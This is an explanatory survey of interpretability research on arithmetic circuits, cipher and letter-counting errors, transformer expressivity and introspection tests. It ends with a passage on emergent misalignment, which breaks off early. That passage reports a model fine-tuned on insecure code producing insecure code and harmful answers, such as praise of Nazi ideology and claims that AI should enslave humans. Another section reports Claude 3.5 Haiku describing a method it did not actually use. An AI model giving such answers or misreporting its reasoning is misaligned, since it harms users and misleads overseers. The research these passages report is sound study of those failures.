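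## Ordinary addition in language models: what the internals do and what the model says

Small networks trained only on modular addition are easier to analyse than a language model, which learns ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text. A language model can often answer "36+59=" with a single token, so it has to compute the whole sum in one pass through its layers, without writing out intermediate steps. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three research groups published accounts of how models do this, but disagreed about whether the process counts as an algorithm. One group, at Anthropic, also asked the model how it had done the sum, and it described a method that the researchers had not found inside it.

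### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. It describes two groups of features working in parallel. One group estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which supports sums near 92. The other group works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, which supports sums ending in 5. In the last layers, the two results together favour 95.

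The last digit of a sum and an estimate that is off by less than 5 are enough to determine the sum. For example, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the sum is 95, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The network doesn't need a separate step for carrying, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes any carry from the last digits.

The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a companion paper, explains that a network needs such entries because of the way a feature combines its inputs. The feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and responds only if that value is above zero. The values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to at least one of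 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't make 5. So no feature can recognise all the sums that make 5 and no others in one step, and the network first has to recognise particular combinations.

The 6 + 9 feature is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are numbered from a base year of 1959, so the model has to add 36 to 1959 to predict the date, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 features with 9 + 9 features, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to addition in general, not just to sums written with a plus sign.

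### From activations to an attribution graph

Anthropic's researchers found these paths by drawing an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that takes the same input as a feed-forward layer and learns to produce the same output using only a few active features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations the network has already computed, a transcoder also imitates the step that computes them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had used transcoders to trace circuits in 2024.

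Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the vector that enters layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists how strongly each feature is active, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's imitation of the feed-forward layer's output. E and D are the transcoder's learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises the transcoder for differences between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, and for using many features.

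The researchers replace all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder to make a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt they add corrections, called error nodes, wherever it differs from the original. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features missed. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph doesn't show where they come from.

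With attention fixed, the influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

For example, if the 6 + 9 feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "sum ends in 5" feature is 0.4, the arrow between them has a strength of 0.8. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and what remains explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

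Features are easy to mislabel. Ameisen and colleagues first took a 6 + 9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because a 5 kept appearing next in the examples of ordinary text they looked at. They noticed the mistake when they plotted the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers have no such complete set of cases for checking a feature that seems to represent harmful requests or unknown people.

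The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by intervening on that model. For 36 + 59, they reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the estimate without disturbing the last-digit path. The graph thus predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the new value.

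### How closely the replacement matches the model

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose their published examples from these successes.

Ameisen and colleagues report several measures of how closely the replacement matches the original model. In a small 18-layer research model, the replacement without corrections chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts the original got wrong and those on which it was at least 80% confident. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and its average error in reproducing the feed-forward outputs was 21.7%. In one example graph, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of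 the input to the important nodes, and error nodes supplied the rest. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because paths stop at error nodes.

The graphs predict the effects of interventions better than these gaps might suggest. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the agreement is automatic, because their interventions hold part of the network fixed, which guarantees certain direct effects on other features. They therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

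Holding attention fixed means the graph can miss steps that work through attention. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows Haiku answering "B" because a feature has marked option B as correct, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. This matters less for addition, where attention seems mainly to bring the two numbers together at the equals sign.

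A more basic worry is that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this in a toy network that computes logical functions by a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matched the network's behaviour but not the steps it used. The penalty on active features encourages this, because a feature that writes directly to a late layer avoids the penalty for the features in between. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the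 same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a mild case of this with a prompt about capitals and countries. The graph from single-layer transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but it could also hide a real interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Haiku may likewise use more steps to compute 36 + 59 than its graph shows.

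The method has spread despite these doubts. Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability tools, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that also process images, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of the grouping that researchers had done by hand.

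### A bag of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already studied arithmetic in the neurons themselves, without a replacement model, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They tested all four basic operations in four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). To find which components mattered, they patched single components from one problem, such as 21 + 17, into another, such as 226 − 68, and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted.

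In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer there. When Nikankin and colleagues set everything outside this circuit to its average activation, the circuit preserved 96% of the score for the correct answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get the arithmetic right.

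They then plotted the activity of each of these neurons for every pair of numbers. One neuron is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the tokens in that range. Others respond, for example, when a number is even or falls within a certain range. A program assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covered. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Many neurons each contribute a little to the answer and none determines it alone, which Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics".

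They tested this by removing neurons. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer from several rules that applied to the same problem brought accuracy close to zero. The rules had developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

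The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected problems that the model got wrong to have fewer relevant neurons, but on average they had more. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems. Measuring that push helps to explain a failure afterwards, but a list of rules would not have predicted which problems the model would get wrong.

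### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. In all three, the activations for a number a closely followed a combination of a straight line and four circles:

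a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for a line with several circles. They propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
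| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 or 195 |

The straight line then separates 95 from 195.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by patching it into their activations. For example, they might run GPT-J on 12 + 59, replace the activations for 12 with the helix's version of 36, and measure how much the logit for 95 rose. At the best layer, the logit rose by 7.21 on average, about 86% of the 8.34 rise from patching in the real activations. A general-purpose compression to the same number of dimensions gave a rise of 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the helix's result did not come just from the formula's flexibility.

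In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert this into the answer. With all but 1% of its neurons fixed at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark then replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with formulas combining linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. The neurons kept roughly 75% of the performance they had with their real inputs.

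They could not isolate the step that makes the helix for the sum, and they acknowledge the clock may be only one of several methods the models use. This helix also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### One neuron described in two ways

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, so the rules and the waves describe the same weights. The two descriptions conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest, because Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the value entering a neuron's non-linear step, whereas Nikankin and colleagues plotted the value leaving it.

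Suppose a neuron adds up three waves that all peak at numbers ending in 5, with periods of 10, 5 and 2 and strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The sum is 5 for those numbers, about 1.2 for numbers ending in 4 or 6, and 0 or less for all others. If the neuron passes on only values above 2, its input is made of waves and its output follows the rule "ends in 5", so one neuron can fit both accounts.

The results from Haiku also fit much of each account. Many of its features resemble the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and the attribution graph also shows the order in which these rules feed into one another. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics". They also see high-precision and low-precision versions of the helix method in their features. But the helix account is incomplete, at least in Haiku, because some features, such as one for numbers beginning with 9, can't be written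 as waves of the kind that Kantamneni and Tegmark used.

The accounts still differ on how a network gets from two numbers to their sum. Rotation would require the network to multiply the waves for one number by the waves for the other, while the Anthropic papers describe a table of memorised combinations. The helix for the sum at the last token does not settle this, because any method that produces the right last digit and size would leave activations that vary with the sum in a similar way. The evidence for the table is more direct, since replacing 6 + 9 with 9 + 9 changed a date in the expected way, and nobody has yet found the multiplication. That experiment used Haiku, though, and GPT-J may work differently.

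The percentages don't show which account is right either. The 96% is a score for correct answers, the 75% is performance after formulas replaced the neurons' inputs, and the 86% is the effect of a patch. All three measure how well a simplified version preserves arithmetic the model could already do.

Newer studies focus more on carrying. *All for One* (2025) agrees with the earlier papers that models solve mental arithmetic at the last token, using information moved there from the other tokens. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that a model has a continuous "carry potential", which it converts into a digit with some noise, and argues that researchers have been wrong to treat the internal states as discrete. If the proposal is right, mistakes should be most common when the potential is close to the boundary between two digits.

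*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit carry in a small network trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The training format put a space before each digit of the answer, and the network used the space to store the number carried into that digit. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics in large models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically. The way a model divides numbers into tokens may matter too. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number like 226 as one token, and cautioned that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

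### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in a conversation. It answered 95, and they asked how it had got there. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The reply is a functional explanation of the kind Cummins described, and a person who followed it would get the right answer. But it has little support as a description of what happened inside Haiku. It leaves out the estimate near 92 and includes a carry that the researchers did not find.

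The answer of 98 does not rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence against carrying is that the size path's estimate of the sum stayed mostly intact when Haiku's last-digit features were suppressed. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones. A carry could still be hidden in the parts of the computation that the graph misses, but even then the reply would be at best an incomplete account of how the model reached 95.

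The mismatch is less surprising given how the model learned each skill. Training adjusted its weights until it predicted sums correctly, by whatever internal method worked. It learned to explain sums from text in which people explain theirs, and most people learned to carry at school. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the method. A model that used a helix, a table or a real carry would probably have given the same reply, so the reply is almost no evidence about which one Haiku used.

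In principle, a model could do better, because attention gives it access to activations from earlier in the conversation, as well as to the words, when it writes its explanation. To find out whether it uses those activations, researchers need to change something inside the model and see whether its explanation changes.

### Experiments with planted concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, first released in October 2025, describes such a test. The experimenter steers the model with the direction for a known concept. The experimenter also tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" this way, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On control trials, the experimenter injects nothing.

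In one example, the injected concept was text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly. Steering usually makes a model write about the concept, and the model could then identify it by reading its own words. But Opus 4.1 reported the thought before its output had given any clue. The strongest model detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, and other models did so less often.

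*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, studied the ability to detect injected thoughts in models with public weights. An answer that denied any injected thought did not count as a detection, even if it then mentioned the concept. The paper reports modest detection rates and no false positives across different prompts and forms of dialogue. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, lacked the ability. It appeared in later training, when developers use comparisons between better and worse answers to turn a base model into an assistant.

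Because there are no false positives, a "yes" is informative, but a "no" is only weak evidence that a trial had no injection. If half of all trials contain an injection and a model detects 20% of them with no false positives, a "no" lowers the chance that the trial contained one only from 50% to 44%.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the test on open models and found that they could often detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things. Such a model has some access to its internal state, but its description of that state can still be invented. To explain accurately how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to identify several ordinary activations, such as the estimate near 92 and the match between 6 and 9, and report how they combined.

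## Errors on letter tasks: explanation from training data, input format and architecture

Researchers can sometimes predict a language model's mistakes from its training task, the form in which it receives text, or its number of layers, without examining its weights or activations. Simple letter tasks, such as decoding a cipher or counting the r's in "strawberry", suit this kind of study because each has a short rule that solves every case, and anyone can check the answers.

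### Predictions from the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problem a system developed to solve is a good guide to its strengths and weaknesses. For example, Clark's nutcracker, which hides thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden food. The paper calls this the teleological approach, and it belongs at Marr's computational level. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet, so the paper asks what habits this training would leave when people use the model for something else.

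Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Decoding is deterministic, so it shouldn't matter whether the hidden message is a likely thing to write. McCoy and colleagues expected that it would matter to a language model, and gave a reason based on Bayes' rule:

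P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

Suppose the model has decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their" and has only "bjy" left, which decodes to "owl". After these words, "own" might be 1,000 times more probable than "owl". If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, P(input | output) would be zero for "own", so its higher probability in this context would make no difference. But if the model's estimate of P(input | output) for "own" is even 1% of its estimate for "owl", "own" becomes ten times more probable overall. If it is only 0.01%, "owl" is ten times more probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so.

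It follows that models should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They should also do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because with fewer training examples they learn the relation between input and output less precisely. The probability of the input should matter less, because a network can often apply what it has learned to inputs it has never seen.

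### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy and colleagues tested these predictions on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words to make less probable sentences, and then shuffled the words of those to make very improbable ones. With letters shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

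They then tried every shift from 1 to 25 on the ordinary sentences, each time telling the model the shift and giving it an example. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Apart from 1, 3 and 13, no shift reached 3%. GPT-3.5 scored 21% at 13 and zero at every other shift. In a large sample of web text, 1, 3 and 13 are the most common shifts, and 13 appears about 60 times as often as 2. A shift of 1 is the obvious first example, and Julius Caesar used 3.

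The difficulty of the task wouldn't predict this pattern, since a person who can shift letters by one place and by three can also shift them by two. The input format can't explain it either, because every shift turns English into unfamiliar strings of letters.

A shift of 13 also allows an unusually clean comparison, because the alphabet has 26 letters and encoding and decoding are therefore the same operation. GPT-4 nevertheless scored 51% when decoding cipher text into ordinary sentences and 21% when encoding ordinary sentences. The difference must therefore come from the text, and accuracy was higher when the output was probable.

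The errors fit the Bayesian argument. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of a sentence to make it odd, both models restored the more probable word more often than they decoded the odd one. For example, GPT-4 answered "own" where the message had "owl". With a shift of 10, which it had learned very little about, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of decoding the message, as when it gave the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy for a sentence about a doctor of humanities.

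Other tasks gave similar results, including one where little difference in accuracy was predicted. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. A general weakness at reversed tasks would have produced a gap in both cases.

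*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but its accuracy still rose sharply at a shift of 13. Gemini 1.0 failed on all shifts, so its results could not reveal a pattern. When models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which people write most often. For four of the five models, accuracy tracked a number's frequency more closely than its size.

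### What the training account explains only afterwards

The account predicted which of two conditions would be harder, but not by how much, and it did not explain some results. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data contained more textbook explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts than the web sample. This may be true, but OpenAI has not published the data, and nobody predicted beforehand that GPT-4 would do better with 1 and 3.

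GPT-4 also decoded "decision" as "decryption" when the shift was 2. "Decryption" is less probable in ordinary text, so a bias towards probable output can't explain the error. McCoy and colleagues think the mention of ciphers in the instructions influenced the answer. In another test, they asked models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. Accuracy rose when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, as they had expected, but it also rose when they added a sentence that described the task only as returning an answer based on an input. They attribute this to a general sensitivity to wording, which doesn't explain why that sentence helped.

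The experiments don't establish that next-word prediction causes these errors. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably favour likely text, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would have to train models on the same data with different objectives and compare their errors.

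### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on it. On the shift cipher, it was much more accurate than the older models, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

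The model was about as accurate on the original rare tasks as on the common ones. Frequency may no longer have mattered, or the tasks may have become too easy to show a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that the model had to compare at least the second letters, it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded improbable sentences better when their letters had been shifted by 13 than by 12.

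OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought but reported its length, which gave a measure of difficulty besides accuracy. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

McCoy and colleagues see both results as support for their approach, since training for reasoning should help with such tasks and the earlier training on text should leave traces. The argument is weaker here than it was for GPT-4, because the approach could also have explained the disappearance of those traces by saying that the new training had replaced the old. An account that includes every kind of training a model has had can't predict the outcome without some way to estimate how much each kind contributes.

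Later evidence is more limited. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports earlier work by Prabhakar and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13 well and other shifts less well. In the paper's own method, a model works out a strategy for a task and turns it into instructions. The instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they spelled out what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped two weaker reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini on its low setting and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both models date from around the beginning of 2025, so these results don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 still do better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

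*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct measurement, which gives small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asks for the shift. A random string hides no message, so no shift fits it better than any other, and if a model keeps answering 13, that preference must come from the model. This would measure the bias towards common ciphers separately from the skill of decoding them.

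### The letters in "strawberry"

For a while, the best-known failure of language models was miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reported that most models answered 2. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 English words and found a significant failure rate.

The usual explanation is that the network receives tokens rather than letters. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common strings of letters therefore become single tokens, regardless of where a word's syllables begin and end. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). The network receives three numbers,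 and the number for "berry" does not indicate that the token has five letters, two of them r's.

A model can learn how a token is spelled even though the letters are missing from its input, because the token's starting vector can encode spelling as well as meaning. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of them correctly and GPT-4 spelled 99.9%. The *Primer* therefore goes too far when it concludes that models cannot reason over the word because they receive only a number.

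This result is consistent with a weaker version of the explanation, in which the tokenizer makes mistakes more likely but not inevitable. A person can read the letters off the page, but a model has to recall the letters in each token, pick out the r's and add up the counts. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the spelling may be harder for a model to access than if the input listed every character.

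One piece of evidence for this is that the *Primer* got the right answer from GPT-4 and GPT-4o by asking them to list the letters of "strawberry" first and then count the r's. Once the model has written the letters separately, they are part of its input. But writing the list also gives the model extra passes through its layers before it has to answer, so the right answer could be due to either change or both.

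*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) describes a way to vary the tokens while keeping the question and the correct count the same. The researchers gave models strings of letters, which the tokenizer normally merges into groups of two to four, and then inserted separators so that each letter became its own token. They used more than one kind of separator, so a quirk of one punctuation mark is less likely to explain the results. They also had models count a, b, e and z to compare common letters with a rare one. The paper calls tokenization a crucial but under-explored factor in how well models count.

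Separating the letters of a word in the prompt tests whether tokenization contributes to errors on letter tasks. Like an ablation, it removes a suspected obstacle, but it leaves the weights unchanged. If the model then makes fewer errors, tokenization is part of the cause. It can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4 also miscounted the words in many lists, a task that requires no spelling. It was most reliable when the correct answer was a common number.

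The tokens don't explain why the usual wrong answer was 2, either. The model might have counted the r's in "berry" and missed the one in "raw". Or it might have been repeating spelling advice, since people who ask whether a word has one r or two are usually asking about the double letter. These guesses predict different errors on other words. If the model counts only the r's in the last token, it should miscount whenever an earlier token contains an r, even in words whose spelling nobody discusses.

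### Looking for letters inside the network

McCoy and colleagues also cite two studies from 2022, by Itzhak and Levy and by Kaushal and Mahowald, as evidence that models encode the characters in their tokens. Both studies recovered much of a token's spelling from the vector that represents it. Kaushal and Mahowald also discussed how a model might learn spelling. Text that spells words out would help, and so could misspellings, which the tokenizer splits in unusual ways.

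This work connects the structural account to the network's internals at one point, by confirming that a model's vectors can contain information about spelling even when its input contains no letters. It meets only the first of the three conditions for representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt from Harding, because it shows only that an outside classifier can extract spelling from the vectors. The spelling tests show that models can produce the letters when asked, but neither result shows that a model uses this information when it counts letters.

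Researchers could test this by finding activations that seem to represent the two r's in "berry" and replacing them with the corresponding activations for a token with no r. If the model adds up a count for each token, its answer for "strawberry" should fall from 3 to 1. If the answer stays at 3, the model is getting it some other way.

Explaining how a model handles letter tasks matters more now that models often succeed at them. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the failure as true "until recently" but still explains tokens as the units modern models read, so the obstacle remains. The structural account explains why the task was hard, but not how a particular model overcame the difficulty. The model could have memorised the answer to a famous question, such as the number of r's in "strawberry", stored a letter count for each token, or learned to spell the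 word out before answering. It could also run a short program, if the system around it allows that. Testing it on a deliberate misspelling with four r's would expose a memorised answer of 3, but would not distinguish between the other possibilities.

### What one pass through the layers can compute

The number of layers also limits a transformer. It stays the same however long the input is, so a longer problem gives the model more numbers to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. Theorists compare such a network with a circuit of simple gates. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines the relevant class of circuits, TC⁰. These circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, each of which can take any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit can grow wider as the input gets longer, at no more than a polynomial rate, but the number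 of stages from input to output has a fixed limit.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the theory and finds that essentially all known results place transformers that answer in one pass inside TC⁰. These results assume that the network stores numbers with limited precision, as real chips do. They hold for every setting of the weights, so explanations based on them also cover models that nobody has trained yet, provided those models meet the assumptions.

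It doesn't cover "strawberry", because TC⁰ circuits can count. Suppose a circuit has ten inputs, one for each letter, with a 1 for every r and a 0 for every other letter. These inputs and five more that are always 1 go into a MAJORITY gate. The gate outputs 1 when at least eight of its fifteen inputs are 1, which happens exactly when the word has three or more r's. A second gate takes the ten letter inputs and three that are always 1. It needs seven 1s out of thirteen, so it outputs 1 exactly when there are four or more r's. If the first gate outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, the word has exactly three r's. A longer word needs wider gates but no extra stages. If the input consists of tokens, the only addition needed is a fixed table of how many r's each token contains.

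Shift ciphers are even easier, because each letter can be decoded independently. The theory therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4 fails at a shift of 2, so the causes must lie in what the model learned.

Deciding whether two points in a road network are connected probably does exceed the limit. In the simplest case, each town has one road out. A model could first record where each town's road leads, then use those records to find where two roads in a row lead, then four, then eight. Each round doubles the distance, so a fixed number of rounds only covers routes up to a fixed length, and a big enough map can contain longer ones. A cleverer method might exist. The general claim that no fixed number of layers is enough depends on a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory.

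The limit also concerns how problems grow, and it doesn't give the size at which a particular model will start to fail. Twenty doublings are enough to cover a route of a million roads, so if a model fails on a map with twelve towns, the cause is more likely to be its training than its depth.

### Why written steps help

Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. The first layer can then use what the last layer computed in the previous pass. To follow a route of a thousand roads, the model can write down one town after another, and each pass needs only a single lookup.

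The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* collects results for several idealised forms of attention, which together give the following picture for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every function computable in time proportional to n, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
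| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits the polynomial result to Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). It also cites Li and colleagues, who showed that written steps let a network with few layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers. *Let Me Think!* argues that one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones.

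These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a trained model will carry out each step correctly. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence beginning with "Those", encoded with a shift of 10. GPT-4 explained the method correctly and had enough steps to do the task, but it decoded the first five letters as A, i, m, w and e, getting four wrong. It then wrote a fluent, probable English sentence beginning with "After", which did not match its own working.

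Step-by-step prompts raised overall accuracy at decoding shift ciphers, even though the theory gives no reason why the task should need them. A likely explanation is that models have seen very few whole sentences with a shift of 2 in their training data but have seen the alphabet many times, so the steps replace a rare task with several common ones. The replacement was incomplete, since GPT-4 still did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 2. The same kind of prompt seemed to reduce accuracy at encoding, where the model has to end by writing an improbable string.

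## Emergent misalignment: from training examples to internal directions to general conduct

Training data can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If the examples are bad in one narrow way, such as by containing insecure code, the model may start giving harmful answers on other subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Since 2025 they have tried to explain it by the training examples, by directions in the model's activations, and by the character the model presents.

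### Six thousand insecure programs

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each response in the training data contained only code with a security hole, with no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers 20% of the time when asked a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% with GPT-4.1, the most recent model they tested, and close to zero with weaker models.

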